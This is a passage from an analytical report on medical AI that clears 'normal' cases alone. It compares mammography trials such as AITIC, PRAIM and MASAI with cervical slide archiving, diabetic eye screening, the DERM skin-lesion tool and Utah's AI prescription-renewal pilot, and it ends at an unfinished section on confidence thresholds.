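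Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a 2022 German simulation that used nearly 1.2 million mammograms. Its leader, Christian Leibig of Vara, set the clearing threshold at a sensitivity of 97%, so the team accepted in advance that the AI would clear about 3 in every 100 cancers. The team relied on the AI's alerts about very suspicious mammograms to make up for those missed cancers.

In a simulation, clearing examinations without such alerts can only lower the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists a Swedish example in which AI cleared about half of 14,772 examinations. Detection fell from 8.6 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about six cancers, and recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%, or almost 120 women.

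Simulations reuse the decisions that radiologists made when they were reading every examination. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?*, Raya-Povedano and colleagues acknowledged that their 2021 simulation from Córdoba, Spain, therefore could not show how well radiologists would perform if they saw only the most suspicious 30% of examinations. The same hospital then ran a trial to find out.

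### The trial in Córdoba

The trial, called AITIC, included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, in which a machine X-rays the breast from several angles and a computer combines the X-rays into images of thin slices.

Every examination went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with access to the AI's findings read those that scored 8 or more. Nobody's care depended on the cutoff between 7 and 8, because the standard strategy covered all the women. The table uses OncoDaily's counts, except for the numbers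 of recalled women, which are calculated from its percentages.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings (two per examination) | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

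The AI cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%), which cut radiologists' readings by the same percentage. Radiologists also found 15.2% more cancers, a statistically significant increase.

Recall rose by 14.8% in AITIC, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6% according to the trial's abstract. AITIC was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers choose beforehand. The margin for recall was a relative increase of 5%. The whole confidence interval is above that margin, so the trial showed that recall was worse by the researchers' own standard, rather than just failing to show that it was acceptable.

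The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women, of whom 30 had cancer and roughly 190 did not. Some of the press coverage got the recall result backwards. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that recall had achieved noninferiority. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, told viewers that the increase was not statistically significant and had met the criteria.

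### The 11 cancers among the cleared women

The standard readers found 11 cancers among the women the AI cleared, a rate of 5.5 per 10,000, although with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.8 to 9.9. Across the whole trial, about 80 women per 10,000 had a known cancer, roughly fifteen times the rate among the cleared women.

The standard readers, who looked at every woman's examination in the same way, found 198 cancers. The AI had cleared 11 of those, or 5.6%, which is about twice what the Stockholm simulation predicted for an even larger cleared group. Dividing the 11 by all 252 cancers that either strategy found gives 4.4%, but this understates the share the AI missed. Radiologists read examinations that scored 8 or more four times, twice in each strategy, and read those that scored 7 or less only twice, so cancers in the cleared group had fewer chances to be found.

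Most of the 11 missed cancers were subtle. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that 91% of them were spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which matches 10 of the 11. A single radiologist, as is standard in the United States, would have found about six of them on average. Letting AI clear mammograms alone therefore misses more additional cancers in a programme with two readers, where it also saves the most work.

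AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman in a Dutch simulation whose case shows how such a miss could happen. One radiologist considered her right breast normal and the other found it suspicious. She was recalled for tests after a third opinion, and doctors found ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. The simulation let the AI decide alone only when its uncertainty was low. Her case met that condition, and the AI would not have recalled her.

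Nine of the 11 missed cancers in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis examinations. Based on the reported reductions in workload, the AI cleared roughly 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 ordinary mammograms. It therefore missed about 9.8 cancers per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and 1.9 per 10,000 cleared mammograms. If the true rates were equal, a split this lopsided would happen less than 2% of the time.

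The AI may be worse at tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may see more on tomosynthesis and so have caught more of the AI's mistakes there, while both they and the AI missed some cancers on ordinary mammograms. In that case the figure of 1.9 would be too low. Other results for tomosynthesis are mixed. In the Swedish simulation, the AI would have missed about 5% of the cancers found at screening. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation with 30,724 examinations, in which the AI would have missed 2.7% of these cancers while cutting human reading by about 70%.

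Newer software might do better. AITIC used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what is presumably the same product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one gave it to 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

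### Do the extra cancers make up for the lost ones?

The AI strategy cleared exams with low scores and gave radiologists AI support on those with high scores. Sorting the cancers by the AI's score shows how much each part contributed.

| | Found only by standard reading | Found only by the AI strategy | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleared examinations (19,917) | 11 | 0 | −11 |
| Referred examinations (11,384) | 13 | 54 | +41 |
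| All examinations (31,301) | 24 | 54 | +30 |

The count in the first row had to be zero because no radiologist read the cleared examinations. The whole gain came from the referred women. If radiologists had also read the cleared examinations and found the same 11 cancers there, the AI strategy would have found 239 cancers instead of 228.

The strategy with AI missed 24 cancers, 11 in exams the AI cleared and 13 in exams its radiologists looked at. The strategy without AI missed 54. ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 with the 54, but a comparison of the whole strategies should also count the 13. The 11 are relevant to judging the clearing itself, which lost those cancers and gained none.

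The net results for each type of examination also hide cancers that the AI strategy missed by clearing them. In ordinary mammograms, it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000, or about 28 more in total, after subtracting the 2 it cleared. OncoDaily describes detection in tomosynthesis as stable. Since the overall gain was 30, the AI strategy must have found only about two more cancers there, gaining about 11 from the referred cases and losing 9 to clearing. If the hospital had relied on the AI strategy alone, those nine women with cancer would have received a normal result without a radiologist looking at their images.

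A health minister could reasonably answer that the total is what counts, because the AI strategy found cancer in more women with about a third as many readings. Judged on the whole pathway, the strategy easily passes on cancer detection but fails on recall.

That answer is convincing only if a programme has to accept the loss to get the gain, and the same hospital had already shown that it doesn't. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year in which two radiologists with AI support read every examination in Córdoba. By Sossavi and colleagues' figures, they found 9.0 cancers per 1,000, against 5.8 in the comparison group, and recalled 6.1% of women, against 5.4%. The comparison was between different groups of women, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it didn't require letting AI clear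 anyone alone.

Letting the AI clear cases in AITIC saved radiologists 39,834 readings, with about one known cancer missed for every 3,600 readings saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do. If a programme is cancelling appointments because it has nobody to read the images, 3,600 readings could let two radiologists screen another 1,800 women and find about 11 cancers at the standard detection rate. If the programme can keep up, the saving is mostly financial.

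If one radiologist had read each low-scoring examination and two had read the rest, there would have been 32% fewer readings instead of 64% fewer, and the single reader would have found about 6 of the 11 cancers.

Cancers also differ in how dangerous they are. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers than standard reading, but 35% more carcinomas in situ, some of which would never have harmed the woman. It also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours. Finding these early may save lives or may lead to needless treatment, and the trial can't show which. Weighing the 54 cancers against the 24 properly would require knowing how dangerous the cancers in each group were.

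### PRAIM: a "normal" tag that did not close the case

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Vara's AI software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, but two radiologists still read every mammogram. For each one, a radiologist could use the usual viewing software or Vara's, which displayed the tag and showed a warning if the radiologist passed a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

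After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one of them read the mammograms in Vara's viewer, and in 5.7 per 1,000 when neither did. The recall rate did not rise. The adjustment matters a lot, because some radiologists used Vara's viewer to get quickly through the mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This raised the share of women with cancer in the group without AI, and the researchers, several of whom worked for Vara, had to change their planned analysis.

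PRAIM is relevant to clearing mainly because it shows how many cancers radiologists found in mammograms tagged as normal. They found 45 in 262,055 mammograms, or 1.7 per 10,000. That is less than a third of the rate in AITIC but very close to AITIC's rate of 1.9 for ordinary mammograms, the only kind the German programme uses for screening.

Radiologists may have missed some cancers because of the "normal" tag. They found cancer in 25 of 107,164 tagged mammograms (2.3 per 10,000) when neither reader used Vara's viewer, and in 20 of 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one did. The tag may have made them less watchful, though they recalled slightly more of the tagged women when they used the viewer (1.2%, against 1.1%), and less watchful readers would recall fewer. The two groups of women may also have differed, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 6% of the time. The rate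 of 2.3 per 10,000 seems the safer estimate of how many cancers a boundary would miss.

PRAIM also provides the best measure of how clearing might benefit healthy women. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women for further tests after their mammograms were tagged normal, and only 45 of them had cancer. That is 67 healthy women recalled for each cancer, compared with fewer than five in the rest of the study. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated clearing all the tagged mammograms, the recall rate was 15% lower than without AI.

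Detection in that simulation was still 16.7% above the rate without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. As in Córdoba, the AI's help with suspicious cases added more cancers than clearing cases would have missed. Radiologists found 204 cancers after a warning changed their minds, while clearing would have missed 20 in the AI group.

The study suggests that clearing saves less time than AITIC's 63.6% implies. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram with a normal tag and 67 seconds on any other. If Córdoba's radiologists worked at those speeds, clearing 63.6% of examinations would save about half of their reading time. (Without a tag to reassure them, radiologists might read normal mammograms more slowly, and the saving would be larger.)

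PRAIM could not show how many cancers the radiologists and the AI both overlooked. The researchers waited at least 200 days for each woman's results, which was long enough to confirm cancers found at screening but not to count interval cancers. They plan to look at those after two to three years.

### MASAI and the value of one remaining reader

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, did count interval cancers. It used the same version of Transpara as AITIC, but radiologists read every mammogram, one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10.

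With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were later 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

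The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is a little stronger than the evidence. The difference of 11 interval cancers could well be due to chance, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction nonsignificant. The trial was designed to show only that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20% (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). It succeeded narrowly, since a rise of 18% remained possible. The AI group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer of the aggressive types, but the trial was too small to test those differences.

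MASAI is strong evidence for replacing the second reader on most mammograms. It can't show that AI can take over normal cases, although people sometimes cite it for that. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a score of 3, a radiologist still had a chance to see the tumour, and any cancer the radiologist found counted towards the AI group's good result. The researchers could count the cancers that single readers found among scores of 1 to 7 to learn how many the AI would have missed if it had handled the normal cases alone.

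Comparing MASAI with AITIC also suggests that removing the last reader saves less work than it first appears to. Reading fell by 44% in MASAI, the Swedish trial, and by 63.6% in AITIC, the Spanish one. The programmes differ, but a service that already reads the Swedish way would cut perhaps another 20 percentage points of its original workload by removing the last reader, and would lose its only human check on low-scoring exams.

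The Capital Region of Denmark has also used AI to reduce double reading. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women screened and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Those figures come from *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, which compares women screened before and after the change. Its early results don't include interval cancers. Until Danish researchers publish those, the increase in detection can't show whether screening is missing fewer cancers.

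### France, where AI would check the second reading

A French simulation from 2026 has an even larger headline figure than AITIC. Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports that AI classified 76.6% of 55,589 mammograms as low-risk. Extra reading of the full set had led to 183 more recalls and 12 more cancer diagnoses, and only one of the 12 women was in the low-risk group.

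The 77% refers to second readings. In France, according to RT Medical, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign, and women with suspicious mammograms go straight to further tests. A radiologist had therefore already cleared every mammogram in the simulation. One cancer among about 42,600 low-risk mammograms is a rate of 0.2 per 10,000, which is far below the Spanish rate, but the first reading had already removed most of the cancers. Missing one in 12 of the cancers that second readers catch is a loss of 8%. A French trial registered on Syfrah is designed to test the same arrangement on current patients.

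The French data on interval cancers are more informative. There were 0.47 interval cancers per 1,000 low-risk mammograms and 2.16 per 1,000 of the others. RT Medical takes this nearly fivefold difference as proof that the AI separates women by risk, which it does. But the low-risk group was more than three times as large, so multiplying the rates by the numbers of mammograms gives about 20 interval cancers in the low-risk group and 28 in the rest. About 40% of the women who developed an interval cancer therefore had a low-risk score.

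Human readers had also passed all of those women, so the 20 cancers don't count against the AI in a comparison with double reading, but they matter for what a programme tells women. If the same rate applied in Córdoba, about nine of the cleared women would develop an interval cancer, in addition to the 11 whose cancers the standard readers found.

### Reading only the suspicious mammograms

After the AI clears most of the examinations, the radiologists' list is shorter and contains a higher share of cancers. In Córdoba, 1 in 124 women had a known cancer, compared with 1 in 47 of the referred women. This changes how people search. In laboratory experiments, people overlook something more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When it is rare, they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say they have seen it.

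Radiologists reading a list with more cancer should therefore overlook fewer tumours and raise more false alarms. Both happened in AITIC. If this explains part of the 41 extra cancers found among the referred women, then clearing helped find some of them and was not purely a loss.

But there is some evidence against the enriched list having much effect. PRAIM's radiologists found more cancers with AI support even though they still read everything. In AITIC, recall rose by 1.3 percentage points for ordinary mammograms and stayed about level for tomosynthesis, although clearing had enriched both lists by a similar amount. AITIC changed the list and added AI support at the same time. A trial could separate the two effects by having radiologists read only the referred cases, with the AI's scores and marks hidden.

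The rise in recall on the referred cases was probably larger than 14.8%, because the AI had already cleared some women whom readers would have recalled. In PRAIM, 16% of all recalls came from mammograms tagged normal. If the share was similar in Córdoba, the standard readers recalled about 1,260 of the referred women and the readers with AI recalled about 1,720, or 36% more.

Other programmes avoided this. Recall was level in PRAIM, specificity was unchanged in MASAI, and false alarms fell by about a third in Denmark. One likely reason is that German sites hold a consensus conference, where the readers and a head radiologist discuss each suspicious case before they recall anyone. Sossavi and colleagues list no such step for Córdoba's earlier study. Vara's viewer also shows its warning only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram unaided, so its marks can't prompt suspicion during that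 first reading. A programme that wants AI to act alone only on mammograms it classes as normal, without more recalls, would do well to adopt both practices.

Nash and colleagues' worry that radiologists would tire faster applies to mammograms too. At PRAIM's reading speeds, radiologists spend an average of about 50 seconds on each mammogram when normal ones are included and 67 seconds when they are not. No trial has measured whether accuracy falls over a day of reading without the normal ones.

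Loss of practice would take longer to appear. At Córdoba's rates, a boundary would cut the workload of a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year to about 3,600, and the number of cancers among them from 80 to 77. The mammograms without cancer would fall from 9,920 to about 3,560, and most of those would look odd enough for the AI to flag. A trainee who learned on them would see few ordinary healthy breasts and might come to think of the odd ones as typical.

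AITIC could not detect this loss of skill. The trial lasted 22 months, and the hospital continued standard double reading of every examination, so its radiologists kept seeing normal mammograms. The radiologists in PRAIM and MASAI did too. A programme that adopts a boundary could check for lost skill by testing its radiologists on the old mix of cases, with the AI switched off, before the change and every year after it.

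## What happened when software cleared cases alone outside radiology?

Software that closes normal cases alone is older than the chest X-ray and mammography products. American laboratories could use it on cervical slides in the late 1990s, and Scotland adopted it for eye photographs in 2011. The NHS now allows it for skin lesions under certain conditions. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions, so clearing a case means supplying a drug.

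### Cervical slides

A technician reads a cervical smear by searching thousands of cells under a microscope for the few that could turn into cancer. AutoPap, which a later owner renamed FocalPoint, scanned each slide and scored how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed laboratories to archive the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of those successfully scanned, without anyone looking at them, while technicians read the rest.

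The approval also required a second human reading of at least 15% of the slides, which the software chose for their high scores. This mostly caught mistakes from the first human reading. Nobody had to reread the archived slides. The women those slides came from were protected mainly by the cap and by their next smear, which they would normally have within a few years.

The largest British test was MAVARIC, a trial that Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues published in 2011. It used 73,266 samples from women in Greater Manchester. Laboratories read some samples only by hand and others both by hand and with either FocalPoint or another automated system. Software-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive to serious precancerous changes than reading by hand, and the team advised against adopting the software.

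The archiving itself did much better. FocalPoint marked about a fifth of its samples as needing no further review. If laboratories had archived only the routine screening samples among these, they would have missed less than 1% of the serious changes. Most of the 8% must therefore have come from slides that people did read, with the software directing them to a few areas of each slide. (As in the Stockholm mammography study, nobody could count the disease that both methods missed.)

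England has since eliminated most of the slide reading that archiving would save. By the end of 2019, its laboratories were testing each sample first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Technicians now read slides only from women who test positive. The virus test closes most cases before anyone looks at a cell, so it serves as a normal-only boundary without any AI.

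### Eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment usually prevents that if doctors find it in time. Screening programmes therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two.

Scotland's software, iGradingM, first checks whether a retinal photograph is clear enough to judge. If it is, and the software finds no retinopathy, the patient waits for the next screening invitation. Human graders look at the rest. Philip, Fleming and colleagues tested the software on 6,722 patients in 2007, before the national programme adopted it. Its sensitivity was 90.5%, compared with 86.5% for human graders doing the same first sort. Its specificity was 67.4%, compared with 95.3% for the humans, so it sent many more healthy patients on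 for further grading.

Missing almost one case in ten is less serious for retinopathy than for collapsed lungs, because most retinopathy found at screening is mild and does not yet need treatment. It usually worsens over years, so next year's photograph will probably show it more clearly. If the software missed 10% of cases each time and its errors were independent, it would miss only 1% twice in a row. The errors are not independent, because the software may miss the same faint spot again, but the spot also tends to grow, which makes it easier to detect.

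The quality check helps because the camera photographs the diseased tissue directly, so a sharp picture of the right area usually shows any sight-threatening damage. On a chest X-ray, by contrast, the heart can hide a tumour behind it even when the image is sharp.

In a 2017 study, Tufail and other English researchers ran three competing systems on photographs of 20,258 patients. For retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 93.8% and Retmarker 85.0%. For the most advanced stage, the figures were 99.6% and 97.9%. The third system, Scotland's iGradingM, classified every patient as either diseased or impossible to grade, so it missed nobody but saved no work. It probably did this because England takes an extra photograph of each eye, centred on the optic nerve.

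A larger evaluation in north-east London, published by Rudnicka, Tufail and colleagues in 2025, covered eight systems and more than 200,000 screening visits. Sensitivity for retinopathy that might need a specialist ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The weakest system would have cleared about one in six of these patients, and the best about one in 77. For the most advanced disease, sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.5%. England still relied on human graders at that point. Because the systems varied this much, a decision to adopt "AI grading" would need to specify the product.

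### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is software that assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients whom a family doctor has referred for suspected skin cancer. Staff take the photographs with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, DERM can decide, either alone or with a health professional checking its result, whether a patient needs to see a dermatologist.

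In May 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allowed the NHS to use DERM while collecting more evidence, for a period of three years according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Daly, founder of the company behind DERM, describes it as the only AI that the NHS can deploy autonomously with core funding. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and updated the plan for collecting evidence, but left the recommendations unchanged.

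NICE requires regular monitoring and a professional's review for people with black or brown skin, presumably because too few of them have been in the studies. The product is only for adults, and its instructions exclude lesions that cannot be judged properly from a photograph, such as those under a nail, on a mucous membrane, or hidden by hair, scars or tattoos. Staff have to recognise these lesions and send them to a person, so safety depends partly on whoever takes the photograph.

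A safety case is harder to make in dermatology than in screening because many more of the patients have cancer. NICE puts referrals to UK dermatology at 1.2 million a year. About 60% of them are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer, or roughly 43,000 cancers among 720,000 people. In the Córdoba breast screening trial, fewer than 1% of women had a known cancer.

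Skin Analytics has publicised a negative predictive value (NPV) above 99% for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. But only a minority of skin cancers are melanomas. If 1% of urgent referrals had melanoma and 6% had any skin cancer, even clearing every patient would give an NPV of 99% for melanoma and 94% for all skin cancers.

If DERM cleared 40% of urgent referrals with an NPV of 99.5% for any skin cancer, it would clear 4,000 of every 10,000 people referred, including 20 with cancer. Those 20 would be about 3% of the 600 cancers in that group, a miss rate that may be no worse than a dermatologist's. If every UK service used DERM this way, it would miss 1,440 cancers a year. The harm would depend on the type of cancer, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, while a melanoma can become much more dangerous within months.

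### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with the company Doctronic to test AI that renews prescriptions. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, blood thinners and diabetes drugs other than insulin.

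A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and whether they have had the necessary blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It must pass everything else to a doctor, and it can't start a drug or change a dose.

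The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so they could easily miss a rare but serious error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

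In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. The table converts these percentages into cases per 100 requests, assuming doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the referrals they considered too cautious.

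| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wants more first | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI refers the case | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The 91% is equivalent to an NPV. The equivalent of sensitivity is much lower, at about 75%, because the AI would have approved one in four of the requests that the doctor would have held back (6.5 of about 26).

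A second doctor then reviewed the requests that the first had held back. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, agreement rises to 97%, and the AI would have wrongly approved about one in ten of the requests that needed a doctor. But the figures don't include a second review of the renewals that the first doctor had approved, which could have lowered the agreement. The rereading in the Finnish chest X-ray study was one-sided in the same way.

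Renewing a drug might not hurt a patient even if a doctor would have wanted a blood test first. After three months, the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" or lower and noted no reports of serious safety incidents. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the AI acting alone, because a practitioner had to authorise every request. The published results also came from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors.

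The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair defence of the AI's judgement, but a low standard if doctors often disagree about which renewals are safe.

Utah set a stricter standard for its second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would miss both thresholds, even with the second opinion. Legion's AI must also stop and call a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

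In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every Doctronic order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The experiment's first 12 months ended in October, and any extension required a new decision from the state. So at least until the summer, the best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing had not let software prescribe without a doctor's review.

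The delay gave Utah time to change the rules. According to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs to reach the second phase, instead of 250 of any kind, so easy vitamin renewals can't count as evidence about heart drugs. The state also removed flecainide and butalbital from its original list of supposedly routine drugs. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can cause dependence.

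Utah's medical board had asked the state to suspend the pilot after learning about it from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test and that doctors were still reviewing every refill. The state has since formed a working group with the board. It has also approved AI for acne care and postpartum physical therapy, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These newer systems go well beyond a normal-only boundary because they assess patients and recommend treatment. After any severe adverse event, they must immediately return to full human review.

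### What is a "normal" renewal?

When software clears an eye photograph, its result describes the eye at that moment, and a specialist can check it against the same photograph. A prescription renewal continues a treatment, so it is "normal" if the drug was right last time and nothing has changed that would make a careful doctor stop the drug, alter it or ask for a test. The software therefore has to detect changes that may not appear in its data.

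Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on Utah's list, can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, especially if the patient's kidneys are getting worse. A patient with high potassium can still feel well, report no side effects and believe that their last blood test was fine. The AI could be rightly confident that all of these answers fit the guidelines and still miss the danger.

Doctors who reviewed the interview could also miss a new drug that the patient forgot to mention, because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Access to the patient's health record would help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make this access a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list improved requirements for health records among later changes.

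The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, argues that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. A doctor who renews a prescription in ten seconds without speaking to the patient misses that chance, and Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact. Eight sets of questions may be an improvement on a renewal without contact, but probably not on an appointment.

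Refusing or delaying a renewal can hurt people too. Someone who runs out of apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, may have a stroke while waiting for a doctor. A skin clinic that refers too many harmless moles wastes time and worries people, but it doesn't take away a treatment. So referring more cases can make a renewal system safe only if a doctor can deal with them quickly.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. Under one of them, a pharmacist sees every renewal, labelled as AI-produced, and can send it to a doctor. The three image programmes have no equivalent. The pharmacist may catch a bad combination of drugs but probably won't know about a missing blood test.

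### What prescribers think of confidence thresholds

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority about an AI that halts and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. The AI's confidence would have to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right, so that about 95 of every 100 decisions made with 95% confidence are correct.

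Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not let AI prescribe without this mechanism. They rated safety from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better) relative to an AI that never refers cases. The calibrated version averaged 3.7 and an uncalibrated one 2.1. Many clinicians apparently think unreliable confidence is worse than having no referral mechanism. Even a poor filter passes some cases to a doctor, but it might also make people trust the AI too much on the remaining cases.

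In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, only 23.5% of respondents supported letting AI renew prescriptions for low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval, even for patients without complex illness. Support fell to 14% for complex patients, and was 5% or less for renewals of high-risk drugs and all new prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and the researchers suspect that their answers lean negative.

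Just 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold. This matters in Utah, where doctors found Doctronic's system too cautious and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals. If the system approved every request on which doctors found it too cautious and nothing else changed, it would approve about 81% of requests instead of 72%. A looser threshold would probably also let through some requests that needed a doctor. The state's office says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

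The clinicians' preferences also depended on the reason for doubt. If several treatments were reasonable, 71% wanted the AI to show the options when it referred the case. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, the largest group (46.9%) wanted it to show only the clinical facts and recommend nothing. A normal-only boundary needs a way to detect these unfamiliar cases, because software can be very confident about a patient unlike any it has seen. The survey shows that prescribers want such a mechanism, but not that anyone can build a reliable one.

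### Comparing the four

| | How fast a miss can do serious harm | Next chance to catch it | What the software must exclude | Who sees a cleared case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides | Usually years | Next smear | Cancer and abnormal cells | Nobody |
| Eye photographs | Usually years | Next photograph, in one or two years | Visible damage to the retina | Nobody, unless an audit selects it |
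| Skin lesions | Months, for some melanomas | When the patient comes back | Several kinds of cancer | Nobody, if DERM acts alone |
| Prescription renewals | Days to months | Next request, often in 30 to 90 days | Any reason to stop or change a drug | A pharmacist |

The argument for letting software clear cases alone is strongest in eye screening. The disease usually progresses slowly, the software looks for one kind of damage in a visible part of the body, and the programme invites the patient back. Cervical screening shared most of these advantages, and archiving performed well in MAVARIC, but a better test made it less useful.

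Prescription renewals are rechecked most often, but these checks may add the least protection because the patient may give the same mistaken answers to the same software each time. Next year's eye photograph, by contrast, contains new evidence. Utah's limit on how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician is therefore more valuable than another AI interview.

Patients cleared by DERM have no scheduled repeat check, so false reassurance could last longer than in a screening programme. A skin clinic could borrow this check from eye screening by asking every cleared patient for another photograph after three months and sending anyone whose lesion had changed to a dermatologist. This would add work, mostly for whoever takes the photographs, but it would let the clinic count at least some of its missed cancers.

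## Does a confident "normal" cover rare findings?

A normal-only boundary is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers only if its confidence passes a threshold and leaves the other cases to someone else. This works if the model's confidence drops whenever it is likely to be wrong. Developers can check that on thousands of examples for common diseases, but they may have only a handful for a rare disease.

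### Answering only when confident

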